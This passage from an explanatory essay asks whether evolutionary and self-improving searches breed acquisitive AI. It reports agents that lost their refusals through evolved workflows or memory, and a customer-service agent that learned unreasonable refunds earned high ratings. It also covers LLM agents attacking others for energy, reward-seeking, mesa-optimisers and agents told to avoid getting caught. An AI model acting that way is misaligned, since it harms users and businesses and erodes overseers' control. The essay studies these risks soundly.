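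This matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at fixing code is probably also getting better at rewriting itself, but learning to write poetry doesn't help an agent do that. Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on coding, reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots. On Polyglot, the coding benchmark, the hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and on the other two tasks they did significantly better.

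The meta agents developed useful features of their own, including a memory that lasted across generations and records of which changes had raised the score. The researchers then used hyperagents evolved on paper review and robotics to improve agents that grade Olympiad-level maths solutions, and the hyperagents still produced better agents. Almost all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent.

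Skill at improving agents can therefore persist across tasks, but it serves whatever task people supply next, so it is not yet a persistent goal of the agent's own. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

In August 2026, Changzhi Liu and colleagues published *Mendel Gödel Machine*, which describes another method for evolving coding agents that rewrite themselves.

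### What a child inherits

"Self-improving" suggests that the whole system changes, but much of it stays fixed. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as changing how the model operates and leaving what it knows alone. The same division holds for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for hyperagents:

| Part | What happens between generations |
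|---|---|
| Tools, such as a file editor | The child inherits the parent's, with changes |
| Workflow, such as the number of attempts | The child inherits the parent's, with changes |
| Instructions to the model | The child inherits the parent's, with changes |
| Notes about earlier generations | Some hyperagents evolved a way to pass them on |
| The model's weights | They stay frozen |
| Tasks and scoring | People set them before the run |
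| The rule for choosing parents | People set it, though the hyperagents team has tried evolving it in a preliminary test |

If a lineage acquired a goal of its own, the goal would have to be in one of the first four rows. Instructions can carry an aim from parent to child, as evolved prompts do. A note in a memory file could do the same, and might be harder to spot because agents add to the file without changing any code. Selection on the scaffold could not have created a goal in the model's weights, because that goal would have been there before the first generation. A new scaffold might still give the model more opportunity to act on it.

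The resources an agent collects do not pass down in the same way. Wang and colleagues specify that the test environment resets before each task, so earlier tests cannot affect later ones. An agent that collected passwords or disk space while fixing one bug would not have them for the next. Such a search therefore does not reward hoarding for later use, even if the agent can plan ahead.

The agents do pursue aims within a task. A coding agent will often try another command when one is blocked, which a lander program with fixed thresholds cannot do. But the agent's aim comes from the task description, and the next description replaces it. An agent can therefore pass the blocked-route test without a persistent goal.

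### How refusals declined

Selecting agents by coding score can favour a scaffold change that also alters behaviour the score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects in agents that changed their workflow, memory, tools or model weights.

The workflow experiment is closest to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a frozen model, here Qwen2.5-72B. The search began with a single call that wrote an answer, and ran for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems. The researchers then tested the first and best workflows on a separate set of requests for harmful code. In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on a larger Qwen model spent three rounds on SWE-bench and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers tested it on the harmful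 requests with and without those notes.

| What changed | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful code before | Harmful code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The evolved workflow looked harmless: it made three separate attempts at a program, then combined them by choosing the best. For a harmful request, the final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous. Combining three attempts explains much of the drop in refusals. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the final step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 4.8% of the time. This explanation is rough, because real attempts at the same request are not fully independent, but it does not require any change in the model's goals.

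The search scored workflows on programming problems that rewarded correct answers and never refusals, so a workflow that made refusals rarer lost no points. Adding a safety instruction to the final step raised the refusal rate only from 5.6% to 13.1%. Scoring the workflows on harmful requests during the search would address the cause, but it could also produce workflows that exploit that score.

The refusal rate fell by more percentage points in the memory experiment, but this is weaker evidence about selection. The agent accumulated advice without competition among agents, and the advice came from work in which refusing was never the right response. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%. Measuring how much the content of the memories mattered would require a comparison with unrelated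 text of the same length.

### Refunds, insecure tools and retraining

Agents can also draw the wrong lesson from memories of what pleased people. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they received. In over 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even though this went against the interests of the user or the business. Without the records, they did not do this in any of the cases. Because people wrote the records, the results show how easily a model's history can mislead it, but not how often such a history arises.

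A simulation of 100 customer conversations produced one without that help. The agent behaved safely until about the 60th conversation, then changed abruptly. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. This closely resembles an evaluator exploit, but a single agent learned the trick from its own notes, without a population.

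The tool experiments measured carelessness and had no earlier baseline. Agents made a tool for one task and reused it on another where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of these trials ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. When agents were offered public software with hidden malicious code, the most cautious model refused it 7.3% of the time. With a prompt to check for safety first, that model refused it 69.0% of the time.

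The last group of agents trained on tasks or data they had produced themselves, so changes could build up in their weights. Every model in the self-generated data tests became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One agent that operated a computer avoided phishing sites before training but clicked on them afterwards. Another model's share of safe answers fell gradually over 200 training steps. In a third model, additional safety training raised that share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

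### Resources and shutdown

None of these results shows agents becoming acquisitive. An agent that stops refusing has become more compliant, even with requests it should decline. A drive for power would appear as actions nobody asked for. The main experiments by Shao and colleagues did not measure whether agents gathered resources or resisted shutdown, and the published results for the Darwin and Huxley machines are scores on programming tasks. These studies therefore don't show whether either trait increases or decreases across generations.

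These loops did produce agents that use more computing per task. The winning agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine made several attempts at a task and called a model to choose between them, and AFlow's best workflow made three attempts where the first had made one. Hu and colleagues point out that their own search scored agents only on performance and ignored cost. Using more computing was therefore a means to a higher score, as keeping every token was for the eviction policies, and it is not evidence that the agents would take computing power they could not use.

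The archives would make a direct test fairly easy. The Darwin Gödel Machine saves every working ancestor of its best agent, so researchers could run the ancestors on the same frozen model and count how often each generation took computing credits or passwords that its tasks did not require. In other trials, they could tell the agent halfway through a task that it was about to be switched off, and record whether it interfered. Evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350. At that price, testing ten generations would cost about $3,500, less than a sixth of what it cost to evolve them.

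## Programs selected for survival

In some experiments, a few of them decades old, programs must compete to survive, unlike the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Most of these programs are far too simple to plan, so they show what selection for survival can produce without intelligence.

### Core War

Core War is a game in which people write small programs, called warriors, that try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A. K. Dewdney introduced it to the public in a magazine column in 1984. The computer's memory, called the core, is a ring of typically 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. The core does not separate code from data, so a warrior can copy or overwrite any cell, including its own code and its rivals'.

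A warrior starts with one process, which is a marker for the next instruction to execute. The DAT instruction ends any process that reaches it, and a warrior loses when it has no processes left. The SPL instruction starts an extra process. Extra processes share the warrior's turns, so they add no computing time, but a rival has to stop all of them to win.

The simplest warrior, the Imp, is a single instruction:

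MOV 0, 1

Redcode, the game's language, counts addresses from the current instruction, so 0 is the Imp's own cell and 1 is the next. The Imp copies itself one cell ahead, and the simulator then executes the copy. In this example, an Imp starts in cell 10, and an invented rival loops between cells 13 and 14. The Imp goes first in each turn.

| | Cell 10 | Cell 11 | Cell 12 | Cell 13 | Cell 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
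| Start | MOV 0, 1 | empty | empty | ADD #4, 20 | JMP -1 |
| After turn 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | empty | ADD #4, 20 | JMP -1 |
| After turn 2 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | ADD #4, 20 | JMP -1 |
| After turn 3 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 |

In turn 3 the Imp overwrites cell 13 just before the rival executes it. The rival therefore runs the Imp's instruction, MOV 0, 1, and copies it over its own last instruction in cell 14. The rival is now an Imp too, and the two go round the core forever. Ilmari Karonen, who wrote a beginners' guide to the game, explains that the Imp can fill the whole core but rarely wins, because it turns its rivals into Imps and ties with them. To win, a warrior has to put a DAT in a rival's path. Dewdney's Dwarf does this by dropping DATs at regular intervals around the core.

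Longer self-copying warriors do better because they start a new process in each copy. According to *Replicator Warriors*, a guide to this type, their main strength is spreading through the core and disrupting the opponent's code. Spreading also makes them easier targets for warriors that scan the core before attacking. Players used to call self-copiers "mice", and one named MICE won the first tournament, as Dewdney reported in his later column *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*.

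### Evolving warriors against past winners

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a language model to evolve warriors. The method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name to describe species that must keep adapting because their rivals do.

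The method starts with a single warrior. In the first round it evolves a second warrior to beat the first, in the next round a third that has to do well against both, and so on. Earlier winners stay unchanged. Each of the 96 main runs started from a different human-written warrior and lasted 20 rounds, with one grid of candidates per round, for a total of 1,920 grids. The researchers also varied how many past winners a new warrior had to face, from just the latest to ten.

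Each round uses MAP-Elites, the method that kept the best walking robot of each build. The grid sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how many memory cells they use. GPT-4.1 mini mutates the warriors. Its prompt contains a short Redcode manual, the parent's code, and an instruction to change the code in ways that could improve its performance.

The score measures survival. In a battle between N warriors that lasts T steps, the score of warrior i is

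Σ (N / T) × (alive_i ÷ number of warriors alive)

where the sum runs over all the steps and alive_i is 1 while warrior i has a process running and 0 afterwards. Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps, the limit in these experiments. If both last to the end, each scores 1. If one crashes the other at step 20,000, the winner scores 1.75 and the loser 0.25. Memory and copies earn nothing directly. They help only if they keep a warrior running or stop its rivals.

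This comes close to selection for survival, but each battle starts afresh and the search takes its parents from the grid, so the copies a warrior makes in the core are not its offspring. A warrior that copies itself 500 times in battle has no more descendants than an equally high-scoring warrior in another grid cell that never copies itself.

### Win rates and convergence

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, with one 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. They later tested warriors from the longer runs against 317 human-written ones.

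| Warriors tested | What the figure counts | Share of human warriors |
|---|---|---|
| One written in a single attempt | Beaten, on average | 1.7% |
| The best of eight attempts | Beaten by at least one in the set | 22.1% |
| 294 evolved specialists together | Beaten by at least one in the set | 89.1% |
| A single specialist | Beaten or tied, on average | 27.9% |
| One of the best from the longer runs | Beaten or tied | 84.5% |

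The specialists had a much larger budget than the eight attempts, so the jump from 22.1% to 89.1% overstates what selection added. The fourth row is more informative because it shows that a warrior evolved against one opponent usually loses to others, even though nearly every human warrior loses to some specialist. In the longer runs, the average share of human warriors that a new warrior could beat or tie rose steadily over the rounds. The last row describes a chosen example, which beat 80.1% outright, not the average.

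Keeping a varied population helped, and results got worse when the researchers put all candidates in a single cell, especially in later rounds. By contrast, Beck and Gupta and their colleagues gained little from keeping populations varied on problems with a fixed score. In Core War, facing more past winners also reduced cycles, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. There were 77% fewer cycles with ten past winners than with one.

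Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, though their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to insects and mammals evolving eyes separately. The convergence is weak and shows up only in statistics over many runs. They estimate that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Selection for survival favoured taking memory only when a warrior lacked the better protection of running many processes. On average, the highest scorers started many processes and used few memory cells. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more of the core did better. The researchers acknowledge that averaging scores across different opponents is a rough method, but the pattern makes sense. A warrior with a thousand processes is hard to stop wherever they are, while one with only a few is safer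 if they are far apart.

Many of the evolved warriors attacked and multiplied. One both copied itself and dropped DATs across the core. But human players had invented these strategies long before, and the model's instructions included sample warriors. Under the rules, a warrior can also score above a tie only by outlasting a rival. The runs therefore show selection improving known strategies in a game about killing, which is less surprising than aggression arising in a neutral setting.

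Some candidates exploited the simulator, for instance by making numbers grow astronomically large, and the team had to add protection against this. In *Digital Red Queen*, a summary for general readers, Sakana AI predicts that AI systems will inevitably compete as more of them come into use, and recommends Core War as a safe place to study what could happen. Redcode runs only on the simulated machine, so a warrior can do nothing outside it.

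### Evolution without a score

In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which selection needed no score. Ray wrote one self-copying program by hand and let its descendants mutate while they competed for processor time and memory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the programs diversified, and that some came to live in symbiosis or as parasites on other self-copying programs. Nobody had requested or rewarded parasitism, but it arose because programs that left more copies became more common, and using a neighbour was one way to leave copies.

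A later system, Avida, rewarded programs that carried out useful calculations by giving them extra processor time, the resource they needed to reproduce. Selection therefore again depended partly on a designer's preferences.

Tierra and Avida began with a working self-copier. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago tested whether a self-copier could arise from random code. Their main simulation started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programming language had ten instructions, for moving two pointers, changing a byte, copying a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and looping. Bytes that weren't instructions did nothing when executed.

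In each epoch, the simulation joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the combined code, and cut it back into two. It scored nothing, and it neither added programs nor removed them. The only way for a program to change, apart from occasional random mutations, was for code in a pair to overwrite itself or its neighbour. The reaction the researchers were looking for is

S + F → 2S

where S is a self-copier and F, the "food", is whatever program it happens to meet. One that appeared in a run worked by a loop that copied a byte, moved the pointers and repeated. It copied itself backwards, but because its code read the same in both directions, the copy worked too.

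Self-copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Once one existed, it could spread quickly, because 17 doublings turn one program into 131,072. Self-copiers also arose when the researchers turned off random mutations, leaving self-modification as the only source of change. They arose with the instruction set of a real microprocessor, the Z80, too, but not in SUBLEQ, a minimal language in which the shortest hand-written self-copier is much longer.

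Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute most of the self-copiers to programs modifying themselves and one another. Pure chance may be a more plausible explanation than it sounds. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* mentions earlier work by John Koza, who noticed that random search could find self-copying programs in the language Lisp. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up on the Google system, thanks a colleague for raising the issue that self-copiers arise quickly by chance. However a self-copier arises, it spreads by taking space from other programs.

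More competition does not always make programs more sophisticated. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Coreworld, an earlier system in which programs shared memory and spent energy to run. Self-copying programs with only two instructions often took over. When researchers added a working self-copier that was more complex, its own copying errors eventually drove it to extinction.

### Taking memory without a plan

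If acquisitiveness depended only on the amount taken, few programs could be more acquisitive than an Imp. It takes far more memory than it needs, and even in a core with no rival, it would continue until it had filled all 8,000 cells.

But an Imp observes nothing and can do only one thing, so an observer cannot give it an unrelated task to see whether it still gathers resources. If a rival puts a DAT in the cell the Imp is about to execute, the Imp stops and doesn't try to go around it. Self-copiers in the Google system similarly overwrite the next program because it is next, and they keep no record of how much space they hold.

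Warriors that scan the core are closer to being agents, since they search for a rival and choose where to attack. But like the evolved lunar lander, they apply fixed rules to a few readings and have no model of anything beyond the core. They keep an aim throughout a battle only in the sense that their code keeps running.

Seizing memory in these systems is therefore acquisitive behaviour, but it is a poor example of the disposition people fear in AI. As Pinker, LeCun and Zador would expect, selection for survival was enough to produce this behaviour. Tierra and *Computational Life* are better evidence for this than Core War, because nobody designed a contest for their programs. The language model in the Core War runs could plan to some extent, but its weights were frozen, so writing warriors gave it no new dispositions.

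### Agents that fear for their energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied the opposite case, in which the agents could reason but had not undergone selection. They put agents built on eight language models into a simulated world inspired by Sugarscape, a 1990s model of people gathering sugar on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still. It gained 50 from a food source and used 150 to have a child. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

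Child agents ran on a language model with the same general instructions as their parents. Agents could die out or multiply, but a more aggressive agent had no altered weights or rules to pass on, so any survival behaviour had to come from the models' training or from the prompt.

When food was plentiful and the population was capped, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini mostly stopped moving once they had enough energy, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. This is the study's closest test of whether agents take more than they need, though exploring isn't the same as hoarding.

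In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. The researchers repeated the test with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt. In a separate test, they told an agent to collect treasure on the far side of a poison zone and warned it that stepping on the poison would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (original prompt) | Followed the order to cross the poison |
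|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

One attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have absorbed survival habits from human writing. They take the effect of the extra sentence as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression was a genuine instinct.

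The results fit a response to the prompt's scenario better than a persistent goal of staying alive. A model with such a goal should have shown it in both tests, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials and walked into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked. The apparent aim also mostly disappeared when the prompt mentioned a game. The prompt strongly framed the situation as one of survival. It included a warning that agents would die without energy, a statement that they could "attack and kill" others to get it, and a request for their thoughts and feelings. Preliminary trials with different wordings for the attack gave similar results, but they kept the warning about death.

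Refusing to cross the poison is also ambiguous. The agents that obeyed got about 7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on a safe path, which suggests that most of them died before they reached the treasure. Turning back may have been a sensible response to an impossible task because, as in Russell's coffee argument, a dead agent can't collect treasure.

The samples are also small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-sixth, and the published averages and spreads for sharing match six trials per condition. GPT-4o's attacks would then have fallen from five trials in six to one in six. If the extra sentence made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The paper's statement that larger models are more aggressive does not hold across the table, because neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 attacked at all.

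All of these models learned from a great deal of human writing, so that writing alone probably can't explain why some attacked and others shared. Their later training may explain part of the difference. The choice of frozen model could therefore matter in an evolutionary search even before selection begins. A search that started with GPT-4o agents in this world would have had attackers in its first generation, while one that started with Claude agents might have had none until a mutation produced them.

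Masumori and Ikegami suggest using survival pressure to make AI systems safer, by giving agents that cooperate with society more resources so that they last longer. The Human Progress article warns against selecting AI systems by survival. Researchers could begin to test both ideas with a small change to the Sugarscape world, giving each child a slightly altered copy of its parent's prompt. They could then see whether attacks became more or less common over the generations, and whether well-fed agents kept attacking.

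## Does selecting programs instead of agents keep acquisitive dispositions out?

Self-copying programs take over memory because doing so leaves more copies, while a function in FunSearch gains nothing by taking anything. That contrast suggests a reassuring argument about evolved software:

1. Natural selection gave animals acquisitive drives because animals that held resources left more offspring.
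2. In a search like AlphaEvolve, the candidates with the highest task scores leave the most copies.
3. A candidate's task score does not depend on what it holds after the test.
4. The finished program has no memory or reach beyond its task.

If all four premises are true, the search has no tendency to produce an acquisitive disposition, and a program that had one couldn't act on it. The first three premises concern selection and are close to what Pinker, LeCun and Zador believe. They don't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot wants money because money helps it win, however the robot was made. Only the fourth premise answers him, because a program that can't remember or reach anything can't plan to acquire resources.

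### Traits that spread without earning anything

The step from the second and third premises to the conclusion has a gap, which a formula from evolutionary biology makes visible. The Price equation gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E(w × Δs)

Here s is how much of the trait a candidate has, w is its number of copies relative to the average, and Δs is the difference in s between the candidate and its copies. The first term, a covariance, measures selection. The second measures transmission, or how the trait changes in copying.

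Suppose four of ten agents hoard spare computing time. Hoarding adds nothing to the score, but the hoarders also happened to inherit a better debugging tool, so they average 60 points and the others 40. The population's average is 48, so if the search selects in proportion to score, the expected number of hoarders in the next generation is 4 × 60 ÷ 48 = 5. Their share rises from 40% to 50%, which makes the selection term 0.1. Now suppose the language model that writes the copies deletes the hoarding code from one in five of the hoarders' copies. The transmission term is then −0.1, and the share of hoarders stays at 40%.

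In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the same equation for reinforcement learning, where an update makes some answers more likely and others less. They call a trait that spreads this way a hitchhiker. Animal breeders have long had the same problem, and the paper opens with Darwin's warning that someone who selects for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure".

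Soubki and colleagues first trained a very small artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on each answer's hidden quality. The researchers gave some answers a second trait, which the reward ignored, and varied its correlation with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no answer had the trait at the start, training could not create it.

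They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. They measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model, and the equation closely tracked how this influence changed over 100 updates. The equation is true by definition, so the experiment could not have refuted it, but it showed that someone with access to a model can estimate from samples which untargeted traits a round of training is spreading.

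Useless code can easily hitchhike in an evolutionary search because a child program usually inherits most of its parent's code. But selection doesn't favor the hitchhiking code itself. A rival with the same debugging tool and no hoarding code would score just as well, and any extra running time would count against the program that hoards. The expected result is scattered useless habits, as in evolved prompts, rather than a steady increase in acquisitive behavior.

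The third premise can also be false. A company that evolved a trading agent would probably score it on the money in its account at the end of the test, which rewards holding resources. The cache eviction policies earned their high scores by holding tokens during the test. Whether a score rewards holding things depends on the evaluator, so using evolutionary search doesn't guarantee it either way.

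### What each kind of candidate can keep and reach

The fourth premise holds for some units of selection and fails for others.

| Unit of selection | What it retains | What it can affect | What its score pays for | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Its text, including any aim in it | Whatever the model that reads it can reach | Good answers, by the evaluator's standard | An aim to flatter trusting users, where the score rewarded flattery |
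| Function | Nothing between calls | The number it returns | A larger cap set or fewer bins | No goals, some useless code |
| Code file | Usually nothing after a run | Its own search, and an evaluator with gaps | Speed, accuracy or a better mathematical object | Exploits, including one that filled memory |
| Agent | Tools and instructions, sometimes notes | Files and programs in its sandbox | The share of tasks it solves | More computing per task and, in one workflow, fewer refusals |
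| Self-copying program | Its code, while copies last | Its neighbours' memory | Staying active, or nothing where there is no score | Seized memory, attacks, parasites |

The fourth premise is enough on its own to rule out acquisitive dispositions in a function. Even if a faulty evaluator rewarded greed, a rule that turns eight coordinates into one number would have no means of acquiring anything. For an agent, the argument has to rest on the first three premises, which do not refute Omohundro's reasoning. The agents row also has the least evidence, because the experiments that evolved coding agents measured how well they fixed software, not what they acquired.

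Prompts are hard to classify as programs or agents. The same text can prompt a model to do arithmetic or run an assistant with access to a bank account, so what a prompt can affect depends on who uses it and for what. The reward functions in Eureka are also hard to classify, because each is a short function without memory but helps to train an agent. Protection against acquisitive dispositions therefore comes from limits on what the finished system can remember and access, and calling something a program is only a rough sign that those limits exist.

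### Programs that do their own searching

Selecting a program does not guarantee that the program has no aims of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument by distinguishing between the purpose a thing was optimised for and any objective the thing itself optimises. It counts a system as an optimiser only if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

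A search sometimes produces something that is itself an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Its objective can differ from the one the search used to select it. Evolution, for example, selected organisms for spreading their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, just carry out responses that worked in the past, but people can plan for ends other than spreading their genes, and some decide not to have children.

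The paper's example from machine learning is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully go to the wrong place.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to predict when a training process will produce planners instead of fixed rules. The process chooses x to maximise

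(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

P is the total optimisation available in training, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of options. N is the number of situations that each need a different policy. The program does x bits of search itself in each situation it meets, and training uses f(x) bits to find a program that can do this. Training must divide the remaining P − f(x) bits among fixed rules for all N situations.

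As an example with invented values, suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x squared. With two situations, fixed rules alone provide 50 bits for each, and the best amount of inner searching raises that only to 50.5. With 100 situations, fixed rules provide one bit for each, while a program that does ten bits of its own searching gets ten in each. The advantage therefore shifts from rules to planners as tasks become more varied.

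Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short programs to favour mesa-optimisers, since a general method for solving mazes takes less code than a list of turns for one long maze. Memory also favours them, while a penalty on running time works against them. FunSearch prefers shorter functions, which favours mesa-optimisers, but it also sets a time limit, which works against them.

They also note that a search that improves a program in small steps may never reach a planner, because an incomplete planning algorithm scores badly. Language models largely remove this obstacle because they have been trained on many complete search algorithms and can write one in a single edit.

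AlphaEvolve has produced programs that are themselves optimisers. Its programs for arranging spheres and multiplying matrices search through millions of possibilities. The matrix program's objective differed slightly from the evaluator's, because it minimised an error while the evaluator counted multiplications. This is a small, harmless case of the mismatch between objectives that worries Hubinger and colleagues.

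It was harmless because the program could only change a list of matrix weights, which is the best reply to the objection. The Utrecht group's point about chess programs applies here too, since renting a computer was not among the program's options. The objection refutes the claim that evolved programs cannot pursue objectives, but it doesn't show that evolved code files have acquisitive dispositions. Those would also require a search space that includes actions in the world and an objective that lasts beyond the run. Evolved coding agents meet the first condition, but so far their objective changes with every task description.

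### Strategies that work everywhere

A search that covers many tasks might favour general strategies over task-specific skills. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a reward and does that.

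A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, each of which adds 1% to the weight of any strategy that succeeds. A general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of a specialized strategy that works in only one environment. If training uses that environment alone, both grow equally and the general strategy stays a thousand times weaker. If training is spread evenly over ten environments, each specialized strategy gets 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold, while the general strategy gets all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold. It ends with nearly eight times the weight of any specialized strategy. This assumes that the general strategy works as well as the specialized one in every environment, and that practice in one environment carries over fully to the rest.

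*Physics of RL*, a post with a more careful toy model, similarly concludes that reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if training was varied enough. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the variety had to increase by a roughly constant factor for reward-seeking to dominate.

The reasoning could extend to hoarding, though neither model addresses it. As Omohundro argued, money and computing time are useful for many tasks, so a habit of collecting them might grow in the same way while each specialized skill grew slowly.

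The reply is that a trait can be useful in every environment without being bad. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* noted, arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking rewards. Varied environments would also favour a habit of reading instructions carefully, which would compete with hoarding for the same updates. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It adds that some training techniques can make well-behaved motivations nearly as successful.

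Experiments on reward-seeking have disagreed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of training, that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, reports that the same method did not show this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the first result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

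So far, the objection is weak for most evolutionary searches, because each run uses a frozen model and works on one problem. FunSearch, for example, didn't score its cap set functions on bin packing. The objection is stronger for searches that score agents on many kinds of work, and strongest for those that also train the model.

### Dispositions in the model that writes the edits

The Price equation divides evolutionary change into two terms, one for selection and one for changes made during copying. In these searches the language model makes those changes, and when lineages are short their effect may be larger than that of selection. A language model could tend to add code that reserves extra memory or requests wider permissions in every lineage, regardless of score. In the studies of evolved prompts, the models mostly tended towards good behaviour, but the model in AlphaEvolve's guard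 puzzle planned an attack.

If developers train each new model on text from the last one, such tendencies could also outlive the model that started them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through three lineages of language models for ten generations. The first models learned it from text about owls, and the later generations trained on numbers. A keyword search detected the trait in 56% of answers in the first generation and 21% in the tenth. It found the trait in none of the 300 answers from the original model. A measure of the models' internal activity declined more slowly than the visible behaviour, so testing behaviour alone could underestimate what a model has inherited.

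A defender of the reassuring argument can reply that none of this comes from evolution, because a frozen model has the same tendencies before the search begins, and they would affect any code it wrote, including code an engineer requested directly. The defender can also point out that a short function gives such a tendency little room and that people can read it. Both points are right, but a defender who relies on them is claiming only that selection by task score doesn't create acquisitive dispositions, and has given up the claim that searching over programs keeps them out. If the search produces large code files that nobody reads in full, keeping such dispositions out depends on the model and on how well people inspect the result.

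### Firms as breeders

The reassuring argument applies to what happens inside one search, whereas Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, is concerned with selection afterwards. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that companies and militaries will act as an environment for AI systems. Systems vary, developers copy the successful ones into the next generation, and some spread further than others. These are the conditions for natural selection, however each system was produced.

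Hendrycks argues that competition may weaken safety measures and leave natural selection as a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. In his example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options. It may rarely use them, but it does better when an undetected crime would be profitable, so its owner gains on rivals and other companies copy the design. He thinks one developer's careful work can't prevent this, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete the careful ones. He also expects the process to be fast, because it depends on the number of generations, and software could go through many in a few minutes.

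"Selfish" has a broad meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, uses it for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. An AI system that helps people build more intelligent successors counts as selfish if those successors are harder to understand, even if the system doesn't intend that result. A system could be selfish in this sense, and spread widely, without having an acquisitive disposition.

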